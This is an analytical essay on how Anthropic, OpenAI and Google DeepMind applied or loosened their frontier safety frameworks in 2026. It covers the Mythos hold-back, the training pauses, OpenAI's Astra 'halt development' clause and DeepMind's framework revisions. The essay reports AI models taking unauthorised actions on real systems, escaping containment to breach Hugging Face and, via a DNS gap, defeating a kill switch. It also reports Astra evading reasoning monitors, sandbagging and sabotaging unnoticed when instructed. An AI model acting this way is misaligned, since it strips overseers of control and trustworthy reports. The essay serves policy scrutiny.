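Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reproduces the changelog containing the company's defence. The weapons threshold that called for ASL-3 concerned large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards for all kinds of requests, was more likely than theft to cause this. It added that employees did not change the risk much because few of them could steal a model. The lower threshold for AI research,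 which also called for ASL-3 security, was mostly about a model sabotaging the company from within, which does not require theft.

This is a better argument for leaving out spies than for leaving out disgruntled engineers. A government that obtained the weights would probably keep them to itself, but an angry employee could post them online, giving large numbers of people a model without safeguards that the company could never patch. The argument also doesn't explain the timing, because Anthropic could have made it in October 2024, when it set the original scope. The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic's security did not meet the old wording in May 2025. If so, the old policy would have required it to hold Opus 4 until the security was ready, and the footnote let it avoid a delay. Anthropic loosened the promise openly and kept to the looser version, but it has not shown whether it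 could have met the earlier standard, so outsiders can't check whether the suspicion is right.

### Mythos and a danger missing from the table

Anthropic revealed a model called Mythos in April 2026 but did not offer it to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company held it back partly because it considered the model too dangerous, as Mythos was extremely good at getting past cybersecurity defences.

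Anthropic's policy did not require it to hold Mythos back. The policy's table of dangerous abilities has rows for known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that might sabotage important work, and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. The changelog records no revision since February 2026 that added or removed such a row. The appendix on competitors requires delays mostly for models that have crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic had not concluded that Mythos had crossed it.

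The closest provision was the sentence about strongly considering a pause in other cases. Anthropic added it in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on 2 April, so it was a few weeks old at most. The company may or may not have had Mythos in mind, and it was already free to pause without the sentence.

Anthropic still acted as it would under an if-then commitment. The model could do something dangerous, so the company waited until it had safeguards, even though its policy leaves out that kind of harm and it had never written down such a rule. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

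By waiting, Anthropic gave up about two months of sales to the general public. It doesn't seem to have lost its lead, because Fable 5 topped every major benchmark when it came out. A lab that is far enough ahead can hold a model back and still be first. As part of its safeguards, Anthropic also quietly downgraded certain requests made to the new model but, as Fortune reported, changed course within days after customers and others objected.

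### The pauses of August and September

In late July Anthropic reported that its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on real systems during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported at the start of September that the company had since paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Among leading labs, only OpenAI had disclosed such a pause before.

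The timing is awkward for Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause in mid-August, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused too. If it stopped training soon after the July reports, its pause was under way or had only just ended when it made that argument.

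The company also assigned around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and gave safeguard and security tasks to its pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training. Product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

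Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July, required much less. For models that might carry out sabotage, Anthropic's own plan was to describe the models' abilities and behaviour, and its monitoring of them, in its Risk Reports. It also had to track and report any noteworthy departures from the practices a report had described. The policy therefore called for an explanation after the incidents, but Anthropic stopped work instead. Its criteria for resuming were stricter than anything in the policy's plan, because they made a return to ordinary work depend on meeting a standard. Version 1.0 had worked in the same way. But Anthropic set these criteria for its own staff after the incidents, and nothing in the policy obliges it to use them again.

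Unlike the Mythos case, this episode involved a public embarrassment. A company that sells AI agents to businesses has a commercial reason to stop its models from breaking into other people's computers, and customers might have demanded a similar response whatever the policy required. Still, the response delayed new features for paying customers while 150 engineers did other work.

### What Anthropic declared in November

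On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, reported that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic had declared on 10 November that it met the threshold for automated research, because it expected the pace of AI progress to double. The word "activated" wrongly suggests that an emergency procedure had begun.

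It arrived at this wording in three steps, which Zinner traced through successive drafts of the prospectus:

- On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own research until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened to it in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, along with the declaration, it removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

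When a model crosses this threshold, the policy calls for Anthropic to carry out its own list of tasks, from security research to a better search for jailbreaks. Some of this work was finished or under way before the declaration, so the declaration did not suddenly change Anthropic's practice. Anthropic had launched the security research projects by April. It completed the jailbreak goal in October, but by its own description the supporting comparison used only the bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers, while the policy's goal covers "deployment safeguards" in general. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow. The next Risk Report is due by February 2027.

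The declaration could in principle have triggered the duty to delay that applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors. But in his 30 November essay, Amodei wrote that American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". A rival a few months behind will soon have a similar model, so if Amodei is right, this duty would hardly ever apply.

### The measures of 30 November

Amodei's essay announced the largest set of voluntary restrictions that Anthropic had yet adopted:

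- The company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", as Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models, so that, in Eadicicco's account, safety and security could keep up with development.
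- It moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to alignment and other projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.
- It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the company called this an experiment.

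*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph in which Amodei explained the training delay. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models would need "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". No incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision. The current policy does not require safeguards to be ready before the company trains a more dangerous model, but version 1.0 did, and its reasoning was very close to Amodei's.

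When Anthropic slowed one of its own training runs five weeks after its October prospectus, it also went against what it had recently told investors. After reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic would not slow the frontier on its own and that its core business plan was to have AI improve AI. Amodei had argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that "we must slow the pace" of improvement, but that could be read as a proposal for the whole industry.

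It is hard to judge how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and if the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half of the lead. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier. It could therefore afford to wait, and customers kept access to its existing models.

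Some observers doubted that the company had given up anything. A reader called Archimedes, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether it had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on the later stages of training anyway. In that case, the company would only have relabeled a normal gap between runs. Jacob Young replied that faking such a public statement would be risky, because someone inside would probably blow the whistle. The reassignment of staff is stronger evidence that the measures were real, because a company between training runs has no obvious reason to take more than 100 people off building better models.

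### How much the delay slows AI progress

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, used its computer model of AI progress to estimate how much the six-week training delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Eli Lifland reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the median estimate is only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement.

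By this estimate, every two or three weeks of waiting gains about one day. The main reason is presumably that Anthropic did not stop its research, which Lifland mentions in passing. During the delay, researchers can still do most of the work that leads to stronger AI, such as testing ideas and improving their methods, and the model they start training in January can benefit from what they learn.

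The 14-day wait appears to be the bigger restriction, although it is a third as long. Without a wait, a new model would start helping to build its successor at once, so the wait slows every round of improvement. Lifland's group projects that if Anthropic kept the wait throughout the period when AI rapidly speeds up its own development, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, the delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. The projections for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, and Lifland stresses that they are medians of wide distributions.

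The estimate of two or three days measures only how much later dangerous abilities arrive. Amodei said the delay was meant to protect the weights and improve alignment. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the delay will have been worthwhile even if dangerous abilities arrive no later. The estimate is evidence against the view that the delay meaningfully slows the field. Lifland's group favours pausing AI research as soon as possible to negotiate an international slowdown, and believes that making the risk very small would take many years.

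### Why pause after dropping the duty to pause?

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its duty to pause, and nearly all of its pauses came afterwards. If the duty had been what restrained the company, one would expect most of the pauses to have come before its removal.

Part of the explanation is that Anthropic's models became more dangerous. In 2025 no model had forced the company to decide whether it needed safeguards beyond ASL-3. In 2026 Mythos could get past cyber defences, models acted on real systems during tests, and AI research sped up. The old policy would probably not have required a pause in the first two cases either, since its thresholds concerned weapons and AI research. But version 2.2 did have a threshold for dramatically accelerating AI progress, and crossing it would have called for safeguards above ASL-3 that Anthropic had never fully defined. The declaration of November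 2026 is the kind of event for which Anthropic had once promised to stop until its safeguards were adequate, though the old rule might not have applied on the same day, because it covered particular models and the definitions have since changed. Anthropic had dropped that promise almost nine months before the declaration, and it chose a delay of six weeks.

A voluntary pause is also easier to begin. Under the old rule, a pause could have become permanent, because Anthropic believed that one company might be unable to build some of the highest safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged when it rewrote the policy that this gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold reached. Its behaviour in November is consistent with that incentive, since it declared the threshold met once doing so no longer forced it to stop. But the declaration appeared in a prospectus, and a company selling shares can be sued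 for leaving out something investors ought to know, so Anthropic may have made the declaration more for legal reasons than for safety reasons.

Competition had also changed. In version 3.0 Anthropic argued that a careful company should not stop while careless ones continue. By the autumn OpenAI had paused some of its work and the leading labs had signed a joint letter on slowing down, so a delay was less likely to let a competitor take the lead. Nolan also notes that Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, once its closest ally.

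Perhaps Anthropic's leaders would have held models back under any policy. Amodei wrote that "at many points we have given up revenue" or part of the company's lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. Events in 2026 support this mixed judgement. No outsider forced the company to keep Mythos from the public, but in August it had just had to report that its models had misbehaved on real systems.

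Anthropic's cautious steps in 2026 weaken the claim that it needed a binding rule in order to act, but they don't give staff and outsiders the check that such a rule provided. Under version 1.0 of its policy, they could at least ask whether the required safeguards were in place before training continued. For the run planned for January, the test is whether Anthropic is satisfied with its own progress.

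## What did OpenAI do when a model reached its "halt development" threshold?

Anthropic's policy does not appear to have required its 2026 pause in work. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, however, required the company to "halt further development" of any model with the highest level of hacking ability until it had specified how to protect such a model. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level. It paused part of the work on Astra, continued the rest under stricter controls, and released the model four weeks later.

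### What changed in version 2

Under the December 2023 beta, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. According to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company would train the model further to bring out its dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards.

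The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* replaced these limits in April 2025. OpenAI removed the low and medium levels because, it said, they "were not operationally involved in the execution of our Preparedness work", although medium had been the limit for release. Under the new version, OpenAI may release a model at the High level if it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

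This loosened the rule by replacing a score with a judgement. The score had a serious weakness, though, because a model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test even if a jailbreak would make it answer. OpenAI called this method "flawed" in its change log and promised to assess each safeguard directly, for example by having testers try to break it. The new method is better at finding weak safeguards, but it sets no fixed result that would stop a release.

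OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. Under the beta, it could not release a model whose power to persuade remained high after safeguards, but version 2 has no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI argued that the danger did not fit its definition of severe harm and left it to other rules, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. It moved nuclear weapons and self-replication to a list of "research categories", which it promised to study without setting thresholds. OpenAI loosened the framework openly, listing all of these changes in the change log.

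Other parts became stricter or at least more specific. Version 2 introduced formal reports on each covered model's abilities and safeguards. For models with High hacking ability, it required protection against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale use inside the company, as well as before release.

Two further changes are missing from the change log, which is described as covering only "key changes". In the beta, OpenAI promised to test its models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes it. Version 2 replaces this fixed interval with "an appropriate checkpoint during development", which OpenAI will pick if its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release. OpenAI also no longer promises to train every tested model further to bring out dangerous abilities, and mentions such training only as an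 example of what it might do before publishing a model's weights. Unless OpenAI announced these changes elsewhere, it made them silently. They matter for the halt clause because a lab that tests less often during training will take longer to find out that it should have stopped.

### The Critical clause

Under version 2, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The framework has almost identical clauses for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that improves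 itself.

Once OpenAI has specified the standard, it can resume work, but only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. Under the beta, OpenAI never had to stop developing a dangerous model if its safeguards were good enough, because only the score after safeguards counted. Version 2 is stricter because it requires a halt first, but it is looser about how the halt ends, since OpenAI writes the standard itself and doesn't need outside approval or have to publish it.

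In April 2025, the appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described possible safeguards for High models over several pages, but the framework had no safeguards standard for Critical ones. OpenAI wrote that it had no models at that level and that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". Readers could reasonably conclude from this forecast, though it was not quite a promise, that they would see the Critical standard before any model needed it.

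OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. The company's leaders appoint the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The leaders can reject these recommendations or decide without the group. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

### From the first warning to the release

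OpenAI took less than a month to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to releasing it:

- *7 August 2026.* In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring Astra whenever the model acted as an agent, including during training and testing.
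- *18 August.* In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The pause covered its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads. It also promised to revise the framework.
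- *28 August.* It restarted the large run.
- *1 September.* In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release.
- *3 September.* It released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had kept Mythos from the public that spring for a similar reason, but it had delayed the model's release, not its development.

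The evidence that Astra was Critical was strong but not conclusive. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts gave the model the source code of a widely used browser and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. The experts supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of the protections of a copy of the browser that turned out to lack some of the public version's security features. It needed another 12 hours to do the same to the public version. In a separate test, it took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a well-protected operating system.

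Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, was less sure how capable the model was. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks that involved attacking real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks.

OpenAI could have used these results to argue that Astra fell short of the threshold, because one of the two definitions requires success against "many" hardened systems. Instead it declared that Astra had reached it. Anthropic had argued in February that a company has an incentive not to declare a threshold reached if doing so would force it to pause. OpenAI's conduct on 7 August is evidence against that, since it raised the alarm before it was sure and stopped some work as a result. The formal declaration on 1 September is weaker evidence. By then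 the large run had resumed and OpenAI had decided that its safeguards were good enough, so it no longer had much to lose by making the declaration.

### How much of the slowdown came from Hugging Face?

OpenAI was already slowing down because, some weeks earlier, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the break-in happened during internal tests of hacking ability, in which the models ran with reduced safeguards. Although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised its systems, along with parts of OpenAI's own research systems.

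Astra played no part in this. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

OpenAI's statements are not fully consistent about which event led to which pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The article also explained that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing when a model became Critical, so readers could easily have taken the two-week pause to be the halt the framework required.

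OpenAI's two-week pause was probably not a response to its conclusion about Astra, which it reached on the night of 6 August. The company described the pause in the past tense on 18 August, and if the pause was over by then, it had begun by 4 August. On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had stopped certain training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to make its training systems more secure.

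| Measure | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|
| Pause in research runs that let frontier models execute code or use internet tools | Hugging Face incident |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Hugging Face incident, in the September account |
| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tool-using tests for models at Sol's level or above | Both events, not separated |
| Hold on the largest reinforcement learning run, until 28 August | Both events, not separated |
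| Pause in Astra work that did not meet the new security requirements | Astra might be Critical |
| Monitoring of all other use of Astra with tools | Astra might be Critical |

The framework by itself therefore accounts for the paused Astra workloads, the extra monitoring of Astra and perhaps part of the hold on the large run. These were real restrictions. On 18 August, eleven days after the announcement, OpenAI still had "a significant number" of Astra workloads on hold while it moved them to more secure systems.

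The monitoring also took a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimated that it used about 20 percent of the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. Constantin described this as "a fifth of the machine", which some readers may have taken to mean a fifth of all the company's computing power, a larger amount.

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI stopped the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and continued the work that did. It held back the largest training run but carried on with smaller ones, so it did not halt the model's development in the ordinary sense of no longer training it. The largest run was for future versions of Astra, so holding it back probably did little to delay the version that customers received in September.

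There are two ways to argue that OpenAI nevertheless complied. The first is that the clause did not yet apply. It covers models that have reached the Critical level, and in August OpenAI could say only that Astra might have reached it. For a model that seems likely to reach that level, the framework requires safeguards during development but not a halt, and OpenAI added safeguards.

This reading fits the text, but it would make the clause almost useless. A company that suspects a model is Critical could write its standard before making the formal finding, and the clause would then require no halt. According to the public record, events in August followed roughly that order. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new requirements in place, and announced four days later that Astra was Critical.

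The other argument is that OpenAI had already met the condition for ending a halt, because the clause requires a stop only until the company has specified a standard. By 7 August OpenAI had a set of security requirements and was refusing to run Astra work that did not meet them. It is unclear whether those requirements amounted to a full Critical standard. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements over the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, but did not say when it finished defining them. If some were still missing on 7 August, all work on Astra should have stopped until they were ready.

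Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group is also supposed to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", provided they still reduce the risk of severe harm. That passage covers what the group should recommend when a model's safeguards are not good enough for release, so it would be odd to use it to read "halt" as "continue with care" in a clause about development.

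### Who decided what a Critical model needs?

OpenAI both wrote the standard and judged whether it had been met. According to the system card, the company prepared an internal report on Astra's safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient for release.

OpenAI did not publish a Critical standard before relying on it. In August it gave examples of what it now required, including stronger isolation for code that a model writes and network controls designed to keep a single breach from giving a model internet access. The system card, published on the day of release, also listed encryption for saved copies of the model and alignment tests that can block its use inside the company. It summarizes the safeguards report, leaving out details that might help attackers.

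These documents describe what OpenAI did for Astra but not what every Critical model must have, so an outsider could not use them to check whether the next one meets the same standard. OpenAI broke no rule by keeping the standard to itself, since the clause requires only that it be "specified". The clearest gap between what OpenAI wrote in 2025 and what it did in 2026 is that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and did not. On 18 August, when it already suspected that Astra was at that level, it was still only planning the update.

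It is also unclear who was carrying out the framework that summer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI broke up the group that assessed catastrophic risks weeks before a model reached the "halt development" threshold.

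### Were the safeguards good enough?

Some of OpenAI's results are encouraging. Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in jailbreak tests about hacking, while Sol refused 59 percent. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

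A clean record in such a test is limited evidence, because a model may detect that it is being tested. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to say that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

OpenAI's monitors read what a model writes while it reasons, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling that text and less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI had anticipated models that can undermine their safeguards, and its listed response was to require that the case for the safeguards be "robust to the discovered capability and/or propensity". This means the safeguards should hold up even if the model uses the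 ability.

OpenAI has responded publicly that these findings came mostly from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. This response covers what the model tends to do but doesn't address the concern about what it can do, which matters most if the alignment training has failed. The internal safeguards report may address this more fully. The framework also calls the measure only a "potential response", so OpenAI could decline to apply it.

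Isolating the models was also difficult. In one test, OpenAI gave its models 22 hacking challenges based on the kinds of software it uses internally to contain models. Astra solved ten and Sol solved one. OpenAI noted that it also relies on containers and hardened virtual machines, which separate a program from the rest of a computer.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* (2026) reported another escape on 20 September, three weeks after the large run restarted. An internal research model had got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and OpenAI paused training again. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that the company had set AI agents to attack its own defences, and that their discoveries included escapes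 from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet.

OpenAI justified restarting its largest run by pointing to the new security requirements for training. But at least one restricted environment still had a serious hole when the run restarted, and the means of shutting the model down did not work. An outside reviewer with the power to delay the restart might have found the hole before the September escape, though OpenAI's own experts had missed it. The escape does not prove that Astra was unsafe to release, since customers use it under different safeguards from those in a training environment.

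### Did the framework work, or did OpenAI reinterpret it?

In OpenAI's favour, it had described the danger long before it had a model that fitted the description. When tests suggested that Astra was close, OpenAI told the public within a day, before it was certain and before the framework clearly required it to act. It then stopped the work that lacked adequate protection, which is presumably what the clause was for. A complete halt would also have stopped the safety training and testing that Astra needed, and OpenAI moved that work to the new secure systems first. It did all this while competing with Anthropic. The framework also let OpenAI release Astra widely while limiting its most dangerous features, those for advanced hacking, to a small group of testers.

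Critics can reply that OpenAI resolved every unclear point in the way that let it continue. It applied "halt" to individual workloads, although the clause is about developing a model. It wrote the missing standard in a few weeks, with a valuable product nearly finished, and then decided that it had met it. It did not update the framework first. If a company may end a halt by writing its own rules, it can write them in time for its launch. Anyone who had read the clause in 2025 would probably have expected a longer halt, or at least a public document explaining why it ended.

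The critics have the better reading of the text. OpenAI met the requirement for safeguards during development, as far as outsiders can tell. But it only partly halted development, and it never made the update it had expected to make.

Even so, the clause probably changed what the company did. The Hugging Face incident had already led OpenAI to pause some training, and would have led it to tighten security in any case. But Astra was not involved, so without a written threshold OpenAI would have had less reason to treat it more strictly than its other models, to monitor all of its tool use, or to tell the public that it might be dangerous while still deciding how to release it. These effects fall short of a halt, but they are what one would hope for from a framework that a company writes and interprets itself.

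The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI does not seem to have used this option, which it would have had to announce publicly.

### The rewrite that has not appeared

In August OpenAI wrote that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as release and to suit more capable models. The press called this a rewrite. Constantin reported the company as saying that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. This seems slightly at odds with the events of August, when the framework's description of a Critical hacking model fitted Astra well. The framework was incomplete because OpenAI had left part of it blank.

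A possible replacement appeared on 28 September in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power regulators use them. OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices".

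Requiring OpenAI to make a convincing safety case before every large run could be stricter than the present rule. Under version 2, development continues unless someone finds that a model has crossed a threshold, so weak or late testing makes it more likely to continue. With the stricter rule, missing evidence would count against continuing. However, OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and expects its early published guidelines to change. If it wrote and approved its own safety cases, it would also have the same conflict of interest that it had over Astra.

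OpenAI may soon need a Critical standard for biology, where the framework also requires a halt. It has started work on this one earlier. It is developing four detailed scenarios of how an expert might misuse a model to create a new pathogen, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. It has also begun to list possible safeguards. Astra scored below the warning level on all four tests that OpenAI now uses for this threshold, although the company describes those levels as preliminary and says they were difficult to set. If OpenAI publishes the standard before a model reaches the threshold, outsiders will be able to judge the next halt against it.

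OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. Version 2, now more than a year and a half old, still contains the sentence "We do not currently possess any models that have Critical levels of capability." In May, when it published a separate document about its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, outlines its safeguards from research to release. OpenAI has promised to review the framework at least once a year, but a review need not lead to changes.

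## Have Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI kept to their frameworks?

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok) have all signed the Seoul commitments and published safety frameworks, but their frameworks have been tested less often than Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Google DeepMind added safeguards when a model came close to its weapons threshold in 2025, then rewrote the threshold seven weeks later. Meta does not appear to have declared any model dangerous enough to trigger its promise to stop development. xAI missed its deadline for finishing a framework and released its best model before the framework was finished.

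### Four versions of Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each one as an early warning that a model may reach the critical level before the next round of tests. It lists four versions of the framework, and the latest, from April 2026, still seems to be in force in December.

| Version | Dangerous abilities | Security of the weights | Models that might escape human control |
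|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Autonomy, biology, cyberattacks, AI research | Security levels not tied to thresholds | No separate threshold |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research | A recommended level for each of these thresholds | Thresholds for deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Adds harmful manipulation; rewrites the weapons threshold | Level 2 for misuse | "Exploratory" thresholds |
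| 3.1 (April 2026) | Adds a lower threshold for weapons | Level 2+ for misuse | A lower threshold that requires risk assessments |

The April 2026 version tightened several rules. The security levels come from a RAND scale that runs from 1, for stopping amateurs, to 5, for stopping the most capable states. Level 2+ adds measures such as background checks and round-the-clock incident response to guard against insiders and well-funded criminals.

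Google DeepMind also took more seriously the risk of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* described its misalignment thresholds as "intended for illustration only" and set no rule for how much risk the company would accept. In version 3.1 (2026), the company promised regular risk assessments once it cannot rule out that a model could significantly undermine human control. Those assessments must cover risky uses inside the company, such as having a model automate AI research.

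*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of the research centre GovAI, called the update a meaningful improvement but criticised its vague definition of the misalignment threshold. It also pointed out that the two weapons thresholds differ only in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe", and that version 3.1 was the only version Google DeepMind published without a press release. The company did announce the new thresholds in a paragraph added to its blog post about version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025).

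The firmest language in version 3.1 is about procedure. If a model crosses a misuse threshold, Google may release it "only after the appropriate governance function" has judged the remaining risk acceptable. The company is less firm about what the safeguards must achieve. It "recommends" security levels, and it may accept a lower level if it considers that adequate, for example because comparable models elsewhere are no better protected. It may also wait until a model reaches a threshold to decide which safeguards the model needs. Google could therefore end up without published safeguards for its most dangerous models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

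Google's framework contains little that would stop training, whereas OpenAI's uses the word "halt". For misuse risks, Google requires adequate safeguards against harmful requests only before a release outside the company, "not internal deployment or further development". Further development requires adequate security for the model weights, but Google decides what is adequate.

Two of the procedures give Google extra room:

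- When a model sets off an alert, the company's response "may include updating the alert threshold". It may do this only if it judges the risks acceptable and the model still far from the critical level. An early warning that goes off too soon is a nuisance, but a company that can move the warning can also postpone the extra work that follows from it.
- Under version 3.0, Google assessed a new version of a model again if it had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Version 3.1 adds a second condition, that Google must also believe the improvement could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe. The change log mentions only "more detail on our risk management process".

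The second change looks like a small silent revision. It could prevent pointless testing when a model improves only at, say, translation. But the company must now judge whether a model's new abilities are dangerous before running the tests designed to find out.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was among the companies that promised the White House in 2023 to publish a safety report on each significant new release. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, to the public without one. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the company regarded the release as experimental. About three weeks after the release, Google published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and safety tests. In the 9 May edition of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), the company was still postponing its detailed technical report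 until the 2.5 models became "generally available".

In an August 2025 open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told TIME that it was honouring its public commitments and that outside testers had examined the model. The testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, but Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it to the public.

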